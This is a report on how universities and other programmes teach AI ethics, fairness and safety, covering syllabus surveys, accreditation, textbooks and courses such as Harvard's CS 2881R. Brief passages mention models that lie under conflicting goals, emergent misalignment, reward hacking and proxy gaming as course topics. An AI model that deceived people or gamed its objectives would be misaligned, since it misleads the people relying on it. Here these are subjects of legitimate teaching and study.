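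Broad wording has some advantages. ABET takes years to change a criterion, and a list of specific risks drawn up in 2024 might look dated by the first reviews in 2027. "Responsible AI" can cover alignment, fairness and problems nobody has thought of yet. The term also leaves room for lecturers who disagree about which risks deserve class time.

That argument is less convincing because ABET sometimes names specific topics. It required "algorithmic fairness" in data science degrees and "adversarial thinking" in cybersecurity degrees. It is a little odd that ABET names fairness for data science degrees but not for AI degrees. ABET doesn't name alignment for either.

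### Model curricula in India and China

In some countries the state is more directly involved in deciding what computer science students should learn. Kumar and colleagues cite two recent national model curricula, one from the All India Council for Technical Education and the "101 plan" from China's Ministry of Education. Unlike ACM, the Indian council is a regulator and the Chinese ministry is part of the government, so both have ways to make universities take their advice seriously. A line about ethics in a ministry's curriculum could therefore change more courses than the same line in CS2023, even if the ministry presents the curriculum only as a model.

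The American guidelines also have influence abroad. In 2021 the task force surveyed 212 educators in the United States and 215 in other countries about the 2013 edition and the importance of different parts of a curriculum.

### What an accreditor checks

ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* makes each programme responsible for showing that it meets the criteria, and ABET does not test students. For topics such as algorithmic fairness, the programme must show that its coursework covers them.

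Outcomes require more. A programme must publish them, regularly assess how far students attain them, and use the results to improve. Suppose a department wants to assess outcome 4. It might proceed like this:

1. It asks final-year students to decide whether a company should use a certain program to rank job applicants, and to defend the decision.
2. Two lecturers mark a sample of the answers against a written standard. The department wants 80% of students to reach it.
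3. Only 65% do, mostly because the others never ask who might lose out.
4. The department adds a case study to an earlier course, records the change and repeats the exercise the next year.

A reviewer would want to see that the department has this process, has documented it and acts on the results. The department chooses the task, the standard and the 80%. ABET's criteria allow departments to assess only a sample of students and to use indirect measures, such as asking students how much they think they have learned. Judging by the wording of the criteria, a department that finds its students doing badly can be in a better position than one that has never checked.

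The new criteria for AI degrees add one outcome, the ability to apply AI theories, models and techniques to complex problems, and it doesn't mention ethics. "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" is a topic rather than an outcome. A university would have to show that it teaches the topic, but the only ethical ability it would have to assess is the general one in outcome 4, which it could do with an assignment on software piracy.

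## What surveys of syllabi and degree requirements found

Departments decide for themselves how to meet guidelines and accreditation rules, so researchers have to examine courses to find out what is taught. They have mostly done this by collecting syllabi and, more recently, by reading the published requirements of AI degrees. Their headline figures differ widely, mostly because they counted different things. Mittal and colleagues found AI ethics in 2.2% of Indian computing courses in 2025, while *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) found that 37.9% of American AI majors required a whole course on it. The surveys agree more about content. Bias, privacy and law come up often, and no survey of syllabi gives a separate figure for alignment.

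### Fiesler's spreadsheet

In late 2017 a *New York Times* opinion piece said academics were "asleep at the wheel" on technology ethics. Casey Fiesler, a University of Colorado researcher who already taught a course on the subject, set up an online spreadsheet to show that such courses existed. She recalls in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *I started a Google spreadsheet to track links to tech ethics syllabi* that she listed only her own course at first, let anyone edit the sheet so that additions wouldn't have to wait for her, and tweeted the link. It got a lot of attention, and many of the courses people added were not new.

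In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2019), Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analysed 115 syllabi from the list. Law and policy was the most common topic, followed by privacy and surveillance, and 53% of the courses covered ethical theory. Most of the courses were in departments of computer science or information science, but the most common degree among the instructors was in philosophy. The courses were on technology ethics in general, and only some were about AI.

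A list like this can show what ethics courses contain but not how common they are, because someone who teaches machine learning without any ethics has no reason to add their course. It also over-represents instructors who heard about the list and were willing to share their materials.

Later surveys share these biases because they drew on the same spreadsheet. Garrett and colleagues used it for their study of AI ethics courses, a large international survey took 123 of its 166 courses from it, and researchers were still using it to find courses in 2026. Any agreement among these surveys would come partly from covering some of the same syllabi.

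### Ethics in the last two classes

Garrett and colleagues also had a better source for technical courses, an earlier survey by Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues that found an ethics-related topic in 12% of them. Across all 186 courses in that survey, including those devoted to ethics, 36 (19%) mentioned such a topic. Even the 12% may be too high, because the researchers "erred on the side of inclusivity".

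Garrett and colleagues examined 20 technical courses that included some ethics. Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics. Three courses covered differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Ethics came up on the first day in one course, but in most it came up only in the last two classes. One syllabus gave it no date and listed it as something to discuss "if time allows".

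The phrase in the study's title comes from that one syllabus, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The finding about timing is better supported, though it comes from only 20 courses. Those courses all included some ethics, which most technical courses apparently did not.

The 31 courses devoted to AI ethics covered far more. Bias was the most common category (87%), followed by automation and robots (71%), law and policy (55%), and philosophy and the wider consequences of algorithms (45% each). Privacy appeared as a topic of its own in 32%. Garrett and colleagues warn against using these percentages to rank the topics by importance, because the figures partly reflect how instructors organise a course. A class on facial recognition might come under privacy in one syllabus and under bias or law in another.

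Only two of the 31 syllabi mentioned traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism, compared with about half of the 115 general syllabi. Instructors relied more on cases from the news, such as COMPAS and a Google photo app that labelled a black woman as a gorilla. Just one course mentioned accessibility for disabled people.

### Build, assess and govern

In *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (2022), Javed, Nasir and colleagues looked for a way to sort syllabi that relied less on human judgement. They started with Fiesler's spreadsheet, which listed 259 courses in January 2021, and kept the 123 that had a public syllabus in English and mentioned AI or a related term. They then searched for courses in regions that the spreadsheet covered poorly and added 43. Even so, 116 of the final 166 courses were in North America.

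They used a topic model, which finds themes from the words that documents have in common:

1. Software strips each syllabus down to its meaningful words and reduces them to their dictionary forms.
2. The model looks for groups of words that tend to turn up in the same syllabi, such as "law", "data" and "security".
3. It describes each syllabus as a mixture of these groups, perhaps 35% of one and 10% of another.
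4. Two experts read the most probable words in each group and give it a name.

The model produced ten groups. Javed and colleagues set aside five that were about course administration, with words such as "grade" and "presentation". The table breaks down the content of courses from different departments by the other five groups.

| Department | Courses | Media and society | Philosophy | Responsibility | Data security | Applications |
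| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 71 | 16% | 19% | 23% | 21% | 21% |
| Humanities | 62 | 31% | 18% | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Law | 5 | 9% | 17% | 15% | 45% | 15% |
| Two or more departments | 28 | 17% | 31% | 14% | 15% | 22% |

Javed and colleagues also counted verbs that indicate a kind of learning, such as "define" for remembering. Combining the two analyses, they concluded that AI ethics teaching falls into three separate approaches. Computer science departments teach students to build responsible systems. Courses shared between departments teach students to assess systems by philosophical and practical standards. Humanities and law departments teach the concepts and rules students need to govern systems. The researchers worry that engineers will learn to design systems with little idea of whether those systems are legal or socially desirable, while lawyers will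 learn to see risks but not to weigh them against benefits. They recommend a general ethics module taught across disciplines, followed by one specific to the student's profession.

The worry is reasonable, but the table supports only part of the argument. If every topic got equal space, each figure would be 20%. One topic clearly leads in humanities departments and another in shared courses, but the figures for computer science courses range only from 16% to 23%, so "build" describes a slight leaning. The most striking figure, 45% for data security in law departments, comes from five courses. The method also relies on human judgement again at step 4, when the experts choose the names.

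### Seventy-five courses in India

Mittal and colleagues collected computing courses of all kinds and checked how many covered AI ethics, whereas the spreadsheet surveys started from courses already identified as being about ethics. They began with the top 100 engineering institutions in India's national ranking. Fewer than half had detailed curricula or syllabi on their websites, so the team also searched the personal pages of lecturers who specialised in AI. They read the syllabi as they stood in June 2025. If a course's title or description didn't mention AI ethics, they checked the learning outcomes for related subjects such as fairness, privacy or safety.

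Substantive AI ethics content appeared in 75 of the 3,395 courses, or 2.21%. About 45 of these spent a single session on it, and another 15 spent two. About ten spent a week, meaning three to five sessions, and about five were entirely about AI ethics. Most of the American courses in *How AI Ethics is Taught* also gave the subject one or two sessions.

More than 90% of the 75 syllabi listed no reading on ethics. They relied on technical textbooks, including Russell and Norvig's. Mittal and colleagues cite its third edition, which has a six-page section on ethics near the end, though the courses may use a different edition. None of the syllabi described an assessment on AI ethics, but many gave little detail about exams and assignments, so some courses may have included one.

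The true share might be higher or lower than 2.21%. The sample leaves out lower-ranked colleges and any course whose syllabus wasn't online, and instructors who publish their materials may differ from those who don't. A syllabus that only lists technical topics could also easily leave out a lecture on fairness.

### Ethics requirements in American AI degrees

Universities in the United States have been adding AI degrees quickly. Muzny and colleagues counted 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April. They searched the websites of 569 universities and colleges that together produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. People checked the pages found by search software and a language model, as about a third of the first links were wrong. Of the 569 schools, 249 (44%) had at least one AI programme, such as a major, a minor or a specialisation within another degree.

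Complete requirements were available for 66 majors and 87 minors. Of these, 25 majors (37.9%) and 21 minors (24.1%) required an AI ethics course. Majors required ethics about as often as deep learning or language processing, but much less often than machine learning (77%) or general AI (92%). All but one of the 25 majors that required ethics also required a general AI course. The lower figure for minors is not very surprising, since 59 of the 87 had only one compulsory course.

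The other 62.1% of majors may still teach ethics in the general AI course, in an optional course, or in a required course on computing ethics that isn't specific to AI. Muzny and colleagues recorded which courses a degree required but did not analyse their syllabi, so the category "Responsible/Ethical AI" covers courses with very different contents and could include one that is entirely about privacy law.

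These degrees also have few graduates so far. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that counted 104 AI bachelor's graduates in 2023. Most computing students take other degrees, and there is no comparable figure for bachelor's students on those. For master's degrees, Grace Barkhuff of Georgia Tech sent a survey to people in charge of graduate studies at 81 American computing programmes. Of those who responded, 72% thought ethics should be compulsory, but only 46% said their institution required an ethics course. The 46% includes ethics courses of any kind, so it doesn't show how many students learn about AI ethics.

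### Why 2.2% and 37.9% don't make a trend

The two headline percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the United States is far ahead of India or that AI ethics teaching grew rapidly between 2025 and 2026.

| Survey | What counts as a yes | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saltz and colleagues, cited by Garrett and colleagues | The syllabus or description mentions an ethics-related topic | Technical AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 leading US departments | 12% |
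| Mittal and colleagues | The course has AI ethics content, even one session | 3,395 computing courses at leading Indian institutions | 2.2% |
| Muzny and colleagues | The degree requires an AI ethics course | 66 US AI majors | 37.9% |
| Muzny and colleagues | The minor requires an AI ethics course | 87 US AI minors | 24.1% |
| Georgia Tech | The institution requires an ethics course of any kind | 81 US computing master's programmes | 46% |

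The largest problem is that one figure is a share of courses and the other is a share of degrees. The first can be low while the second is high. If every student at a university takes the same 45 courses and one of them covers AI ethics, only 2.2% of the courses cover it, but all of the students are taught it.

The 75 courses in the Indian survey came from 22 of the top 100 universities. Fewer than half of the 100 had put detailed curricula online, so the share may well be higher among universities whose courses the team could read.

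The same conversion works in the other direction. The 66 American majors require an average of 65.5 credits, or about 22 courses of three credits each. That makes roughly 1,440 courses across all the majors, of which 25 are the compulsory courses on AI ethics. The American share is therefore about 1.7%, slightly below the Indian one, which shows how much the result depends on the denominator. The 1.7% leaves out every lecture on ethics inside a technical course, so it would be wrong to conclude that India is ahead.

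The surveys also counted courses differently. Mittal and colleagues counted any course with even one relevant session, compulsory or not, while Muzny and colleagues counted only compulsory courses devoted entirely to the subject. By a similar standard, the Indian figure would be at most about five courses, and the syllabi don't show how many of those were compulsory.

Finally, the Indian survey covered computing courses in general at highly ranked engineering institutions, while the American one covered only AI degrees, many of them new, at universities and colleges of all sizes. Someone designing an AI degree in 2025 has to decide whether to include ethics, but an old operating systems course may continue unchanged.

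Comparing the 12% from American departments, published in 2019, with India's 2.2% in 2025 would be just as misleading, suggesting a steep decline. To measure a trend, researchers need to repeat the same count on the same kind of sample. Muzny and colleagues plan to search the American websites again about once a semester, so their counts may eventually show a trend. Even then, the number of majors requiring ethics could rise while their share fell. If ten new AI majors opened and two required ethics, the number would rise from 25 to 27, but the share would drop from 37.9% to 35.5%.

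### Between the syllabus and the lecture

Fiesler and colleagues found research ethics in only 14% of their 115 syllabi. In *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) asked instructors what they taught, and 59% of those who taught ethics said they covered research ethics. They suggest that many instructors teach it without listing it on the syllabus.

That is probably part of the explanation, but other things could widen the gap. An instructor who sees "research ethics" on a questionnaire may remember a discussion too brief to list as a topic. The respondents were also unusually interested in ethics. The type of course seems to matter less, because the figure was 59% for instructors who mainly taught separate ethics courses and 55% for those who mainly taught ethics within other courses. None of these surveys compared an instructor's syllabus with recordings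 of the same instructor's classes, which would be a better test.

Errors can go the other way too, if an instructor never gets to a planned lecture.

Another problem for researchers who use software to read syllabi is that the results can depend on the role the software is told to play. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, scored 24 American syllabi from 0 to 3 on 20 criteria, such as whether the learning outcomes had a clear connection to algorithmic fairness. The model scored each syllabus four times, as an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator. As a department chair, it gave markedly lower scores on some criteria, particularly the accessibility of course resources.

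This shows that the model's scores depend on the prompt, but it is weak evidence of how real department chairs would judge a course. When the researchers used the model to find themes across the collection, its output referred to more syllabi than they had supplied, so they checked its counts by hand. The checked results suggest that fairness was a focus in 10 of the 18 graduate courses and 2 of the 6 undergraduate ones. These figures are surprisingly low for courses that were all on fairness, ethics or closely related subjects, and may partly reflect how strictly the model interpreted "focus".

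### What instructors say stops them

Barkhuff and colleagues surveyed 318 American computing educators between December 2022 and April 2023. Of these, 262 had taught some ethics and 56 never had. The researchers recruited through mailing lists they had access to and told recipients the survey was about ethics, so people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

Of the 46 respondents who gave reasons for not teaching ethics, 26 said they had little flexibility in what their course covered, 21 said other courses should cover ethics, and 15 said they weren't familiar enough with it. Only one said ethics was irrelevant to computing.

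Instructors who taught ethics most often blamed a lack of familiarity for its absence from their colleagues' courses (51%), and 47% thought their colleagues considered ethics less important than technical content. Only 29% of instructors who didn't teach ethics thought their colleagues considered it less important. Each group has an obvious reason to favor its own view. Departments need to free up hours if a lack of time keeps ethics out of courses, but if instructors consider ethics less important, some would use the extra hours for more technical material.

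An earlier survey of 138 instructors, *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2023), also found both kinds of obstacle. Instructors were generally positive about ethics, but some had little control over their own courses and others thought it wasn't relevant to what they taught. Instructors who knew others who taught ethics were more likely to teach it themselves. *Who Teaches AI Ethics* (2026) surveyed 91 American instructors specifically about AI ethics and found a similar mix of strong support and persistent barriers.

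Barkhuff and colleagues also asked instructors who had taught ethics to rank six possible learning outcomes. The instructors ranked awareness of computing's good and bad effects on society first and knowledge of ethical theories last, although 57% of them taught such theories. Bias was the most common applied topic (70%), followed by privacy and surveillance (64%).

Most respondents (57%) wanted students to take a separate ethics course and also study ethics in their technical courses. Almost three-quarters thought a team from several disciplines would teach ethics best, though such a team is hard to arrange in a small department. The most popular and cheapest form of help was more case studies and classroom activities, which 87% of those who taught ethics wanted.

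### Alignment and catastrophic risk

These surveys can't show how many students learn about alignment, because some researchers put it in a broader category and others reported no category for it.

| Survey | Closest category | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garrett and colleagues | "Future of AI", which includes superintelligence and future jobs | 26% of 31 courses |
| Javed and colleagues | None | No figure |
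| Mittal and colleagues | "AI Safety and Robustness" | 16% of 75 courses |
| Mittal and colleagues | Concerns specific to generative AI, which include value misalignment | 11% of 75 courses |
| *A Justice Lens* | None among the reported themes | No figure |
| Muzny and colleagues | "Responsible/Ethical AI" as a type of course | No figure for topics |

Garrett and colleagues' 26% is only a rough guide to how many courses taught safety. A course on the future of work could count towards it without discussing catastrophe, and some courses discussed existential threats under philosophy instead.

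Mittal and colleagues used the word "safety" mostly for reliability, resistance to attack and secure behaviour. Their safety theme also includes safe reinforcement learning, which may well cover badly specified rewards. Value misalignment appears only in the theme on generative AI, alongside misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model will read). Eight of the 3,395 courses included that theme, and some of those may not have covered alignment.

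Safety (16%) was almost as common as bias and fairness (18%) in the Indian courses, whereas bias dominated the American ones. One reason is that most of the Indian courses had only a session or two for the whole subject, which kept the figure for every topic low. Their percentages add up to about 175%, so an average course touched on fewer than two of the eight themes, while an average American ethics course touched on almost four of Garrett and colleagues' eight.

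The topic model has no group for alignment or fairness, and "fairness" isn't among the ten leading words of any group. But bias was the most common topic when people read similar syllabi, so a missing group is poor evidence that instructors ignore a subject. The philosophy group does include "robot", "future" and "machine", which Javed and colleagues suggest may come from discussions of machines superior to people, of how to program ethics into a machine, or of robots in war and care homes.

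The most useful recent figure comes from Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*. Hooper searched Google in the summer of 2025 for AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025 and found 24 that were detailed enough to use, almost all from American universities with a great deal of research. She sorted their topics into four categories:

- **Timeless foundations**, such as definitions and ethical theories: 56 topics
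- **Practical guidance**, such as fairness principles and design standards: 93 topics
- **Here and now**, such as biased algorithms and predictive policing: 127 topics
- **Beyond the horizon**, such as human-level AI and the singularity: 9 topics

The last category made up nine of the 285 topics, or 3.2%. This isn't evidence of a decline from the 26% that Garrett and colleagues found, because they counted courses and Hooper counted topics. The nine topics could have come from nine different syllabi, which would be 37.5% of the courses, or from a single syllabus, which would be about 4%. Still, the figure suggests that future scenarios take up little of what these courses plan to cover. Environmental effects, the main subject of Hooper's study, also accounted for nine topics.

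Her categories separate future issues from present ones, which is different from separating alignment from fairness. Reward hacking in a chatbot already in use, for example, would presumably go under "here and now", along with biased hiring software. One person did the initial sorting and another scholar reviewed it, with at least 70% agreement, so a few of the nine topics could easily have been placed in a different category.

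Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, looked for links between harms and their technical causes, which is closer to what a survey of alignment teaching would need. They have examined six courses in depth so far, three of them from one AI degree programme. All six covered harms such as bias, privacy risks, misinformation and lost jobs, but only courses that dealt with social effects had been chosen. They found that courses with strong technical content often explained how a harm arises but paid less attention to governance, while courses with more social criticism often left out the mechanism. Their list of harms includes neither alignment nor catastrophic risk.

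A survey could measure alignment teaching by looking for specific ideas, such as misspecified objectives, reward hacking and human oversight, under any heading. The clinic scheduler that pushes complicated cases to the back of the queue would be a good test. Existing surveys might count a lecture about it as bias, responsible AI or a healthcare application, and would not count it at all if the syllabus said only "optimisation".

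## Textbooks and courses devoted to fairness or safety

A lecturer with one or two sessions for ethics can define a fairness criterion or describe reward hacking, but has time for little else. Some courses spend a whole term on either fairness or safety, and some textbooks are devoted to one of them, but they usually cover little of the other. One well-known fairness textbook has no chapter on AI safety, and a recent safety textbook has 11 pages on fairness. University safety courses reach few students. Harvard's had 65 in fall 2025, while BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses, says it has trained more than 10,000 people.

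### A textbook on fairness

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, start with how firms and governments make decisions about people. An institution puts people in a table, looks for patterns, and assumes the next person will fit them. Barocas and colleagues call this a "leap of faith", which insurers and lenders were making long before machine learning. They therefore compare machine learning with bureaucracies rather than with one person's judgement. Before discussing discrimination, they ask when an institution may legitimately automate a decision at all.

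They reduce the many formal definitions of fairness to three. For a bank that decides whom to lend to, these are:

- **Independence:** the bank accepts the same share of each group.
- **Separation:** people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, and so do people who would not.
- **Sufficiency:** among people who get the same decision, the same share of each group would repay.

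Suppose that in both groups the bank accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Accepted, would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Accepted, would not repay | 8 | 14 |
| Share of applicants accepted | 56% | 38% |
| Share of accepted applicants who would repay | 86% | 63% |

The bank meets separation but fails the other two criteria. It could meet independence by accepting the same share of each group, but then it would have to treat equally reliable people in the two groups differently. If the groups differ in how many people would repay, and the bank's predictions are useful but imperfect, it can meet at most one of the three criteria.

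Barocas and colleagues warn that a system can meet one criterion and still be blatantly unfair. The bank could accept the 40 most reliable applicants from group A and choose 40 at random from group B. This would satisfy independence, but about 28 of the 40 borrowers from group B would fail to repay. Barocas and colleagues therefore advise against treating any criterion as a target to optimise.

Their chapter on causality covers a question that can't be answered from these percentages, such as whether the bank would have accepted the same applicant if they were of another race. Students need undergraduate probability and statistics for that chapter and the one on the three criteria, but most of the others are for a much wider audience. They cover moral philosophy, American discrimination law, ways to test for discrimination, and datasets. Barocas and colleagues also discuss remedies that involve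 no algorithm. For example, a court might do better to offer defendants transport and child care than to predict which of them will miss a hearing.

The book acknowledges that it assumes American law and politics, gives no practical guide to making fair decisions, and does not engage closely with the experiences of the people algorithms have harmed most.

### A textbook on safety

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, focuses on severe, large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems. It covers four categories: malicious use, such as bioterrorism; races between companies or armies; accidents in the organisations that build AI; and "rogue AIs" that people can no longer control.

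Much of the book is about people and institutions. The chapter on making a single AI system safe has 61 pages, while the chapter on game theory, cooperation and conflict has 84 and the one on governance has 49. The "Alignment" section of the single-system chapter is mostly about deception and the pursuit of power. Russell and Norvig introduce alignment as a problem of stating the right objective, whereas Hendrycks discusses what people want in a later chapter, under preferences, happiness and wellbeing.

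He writes for readers who have never studied AI or philosophy, and says they can follow the main points without the formulas. One of the simpler tools he teaches is "nines of reliability". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% has three. If each use is independent, a system with two nines has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses, while one with three nines has about a 10% chance. He also uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if neither defected. Two companies that each skip safety tests to avoid falling behind could be in that position.

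Hendrycks deliberately leaves many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, to other authors. He includes a section on fairness, but it takes up only about 2% of the main text.

Both books do cover misspecified objectives. Barocas and colleagues spend about a page on them in a section called "Mismatch between target and goal". Hendrycks spends seven pages on "proxy gaming", in which a system scores well on a stand-in for what people want. The healthcare model that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs would fit under either heading. A student who reads only one of the books should learn about the problem, but probably not that researchers in the other field study it too.

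Dozens of courses have covered material from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, according to one author's institute, and instructors were using drafts years before MIT Press printed it in 2023. Safety courses seem to depend less on textbooks. Stanford's introductory course uses mainly research papers, and the readings posted for Harvard's course are papers, reports and online articles. Several of those came out too late to be covered in a textbook that went to press in 2024.

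### Safety courses at five universities

The University of Toronto offered a graduate course on alignment in winter 2024. In *About This Course*, the instructor wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Three of the other four courses had been created in the previous six months. Many of the basic ideas were "scattered across the Internet", so the instructor lectured on those and had students present papers on better-documented topics.

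The Toronto course spent about half its time on idealised systems, such as a planner that always finds the best plan. Nobody can build such a planner, but one can often say precisely how it would behave and then check whether the conclusion holds under more realistic assumptions. The other half covered practical methods for language models, including RLHF and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

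More courses followed in 2025 and 2026.

| Course | Term | Level | Main topics | Work | Counts toward a degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toronto, alignment | Winter 2024 | Graduate | Idealised agents, methods for language models | Paper presentations and discussion | Yes |
| Stanford, CS120 | Fall 2025 | Mainly undergraduate | Human preferences, data, attacks on models, interpretability, oversight | Weekly quizzes, a project, two peer reviews | Yes |
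| Harvard, CS 2881R | Fall 2025 | Graduate, with some undergraduates | Training, security, deception, interpretability, economic and military effects | Two projects, with a final paper and poster | Yes |
| Massachusetts Amherst, CS 690S | Spring and fall 2026 | Graduate | Learning goals from demonstrations, preferences and feedback | Reading critiques, a research project | Yes, 3 credits |
| Oxford, AI Safety and Alignment | October 2025 | Five-day intensive | Foundations, evaluation, interpretability, social aspects | Lectures and tutorials | Unclear |

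Instructors don't agree on what a system should be aligned with. In *CS 690S*, the Massachusetts course, Niekum (2026) writes of "human values and desires". In *COS 598A*, an advanced seminar at Princeton, Henderson (2025) asks whether systems are aligned with their builder's intention. A second Stanford course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, refers to the intent of the system's operator. The difference matters for the clinic's scheduling software. If the managers who commissioned it really want the lowest average wait, software that pushes complicated cases to the back of the queue is aligned with them but not with the patients.

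In the fall 2026 listing for *Computer Science 690S*, Niekum also tells students that standard machine learning assumes the objective is given as part of the problem. Russell's criticism of the standard model is similar, so at least one lecturer outside Berkeley now builds a course around this idea.

Oxford's course was much shorter than a normal term. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) lists three hours of lectures a day for four days, with guests including Yoshua Bengio, whose 2016 textbook on deep learning had no chapter on safety.

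### How the Harvard course worked

The best-documented course is one that the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught at Harvard. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant, 274 people filled out an interest form. To apply for a seat, students had to reproduce a result on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. The staff chose students by their score on this homework, their interest and their background.

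The students then repeated one of five published experiments with a small change, such as using a different model. For the final project, they wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Volunteers also ran weekly experiments. The one planned for the week on deception, for example, was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals lead a model to lie. Barak reimbursed each group up to about $50 for the first project and $500 for the final one, though most groups spent much less.

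In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 23 of 35 students rated the course excellent, and the average rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Students rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Ten of 32 students found the course easy or very easy, and some asked for more technical lectures. The survey measured satisfaction, so it can't show how much students learned, and nearly half the class didn't answer the question about the course overall.

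Barak had planned a broad course. In *Call for suggestions* (2025), he listed bias and surveillance among the ways AI could go wrong, along with misalignment and loss of control. The schedule in *CS 2881R* (2025) has a class on military and surveillance uses but none on bias or fairness. Stanford (2025) kept fairness in its description of CS120, and one of the guest lecturers was Deb Raji, a Berkeley researcher known for her work on bias in facial recognition.

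### Reading groups and BlueDot

Burden recounts that online communities and research centres developed much of the thinking on existential safety in the 2000s. Much of the early teaching also took place outside degree programmes. Students met to discuss papers, usually in groups led by a more experienced student.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the student group MAIA still runs an eight-week introduction. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lists weekly small-group meetings, with only optional work outside them. The course covers misspecified rewards early on, then deceptive models, technical methods and policy. Lecturers also run reading groups. Fithian's *AI Interpretability* (2026) describes a 15-week graduate group at Berkeley on what interpretability is for, which methods work and where they fail.

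BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compiled the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which people could read alone or discuss in a course. Jamie Bernardi recalls in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that he meant to run the courses alongside his own research, but demand grew so sharply that the courses took precedence. He co-founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a foundation.

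All the enrolment figures come from BlueDot Impact itself. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. The later figures include courses on governance and biosecurity. An earlier page, *Who we are*, gives just over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022. The numbers may differ because some people enrolled without finishing, or because many took other subjects, so 10,000 is too high for the number of people who completed an AI safety course.

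The courses are also shorter than university courses. BlueDot says each takes 25 to 40 hours in total. Harvard's course had about 36 hours of classes, and students reported another five and a half hours of work a week, so they probably spent more than 100 hours on it.

BlueDot also claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. This is weak evidence that the courses led to those roles, because many people apply already wanting to work on AI safety, and BlueDot decides which roles count. It also scouts for promising participants, introduces them to employers and offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who change careers. BlueDot says on its *Technical AI Safety* page that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", which seems accurate.

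### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has supported much of this teaching. It recommended a grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot over three years, according to the foundation Good Ventures. That is about 36% of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has raised.

Open Philanthropy also paid the organisers of student groups until 2025, when it passed that work to Kairos, a small non-profit. Open Philanthropy said the change did not mean it valued the groups any less. Kairos promised similar levels of funding, plus mentoring, in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025). It also runs SPAR, a part-time research programme that matched 309 people with mentors in fall 2025.

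A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied to the Harvard teaching assistant's post, inviting other universities to run the same seminar and saying the organisation might help with administrative costs. Without Open Philanthropy's funding, far fewer students could have studied safety before their universities taught it. But this money also gives one organisation unusual influence over what beginners read, while researchers still disagree about which risks matter most.

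### Depth for a small group

The best argument for a separate course is that it gives students time for experiments. They can learn what reward hacking is in one session, but over a term they can also train a model, reproduce a published result and find out when it fails. The Harvard teaching assistant considers this a useful role for universities, because many safety papers report that a method worked once without testing how far the result holds.

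Separate courses can also bring in people who know the subject. Computing instructors often say their colleagues leave ethics out of courses because they are unfamiliar with it. A Stanford course on AI governance is listed under law, computer science, communication and political science. Its instructors, Persily, Reich and colleagues, come from several of those fields and teach material that a machine learning lecturer could hardly cover alone.

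The main objection to such courses is that the students who choose them are often the ones who need them least. One of the Harvard students who wrote *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* already helped run the university's AI safety group. In the teaching assistant's summary of a separate survey, some students said the course confirmed interests they already had. Demanding homework before the course began would also have discouraged anyone who was only curious.

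In Harvard's evaluation, 22 students ticked "elective" as a reason for taking the course and 14 ticked a degree requirement. Students could tick both, and those with a requirement may have had other ways to meet it. One student who was not especially worried about AI risk praised the course but said it had not completely changed their research interests.

A compulsory version of the course would reach everyone else but might lose some depth. The teaching assistant doubts that it would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. Stanford's CS120 may be easier to expand. It has weekly quizzes and an optional review of machine learning, and lets students write a literature review or policy recommendations instead of running experiments.

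A separate course may also give other lecturers a reason to leave the subject out. Of the computing instructors who told Barkhuff and colleagues why they didn't teach ethics, almost half said other courses should cover it.

### Experts from the companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them. Barak was on OpenAI's technical staff while he taught the Harvard course, and he disclosed this on the course page as a potential conflict of interest. Eight of the ten guest lecturers on the schedule worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI*, a course at the University of California San Diego, Wang (2025) thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to its training tool and says that sponsors have no influence on content or grades.

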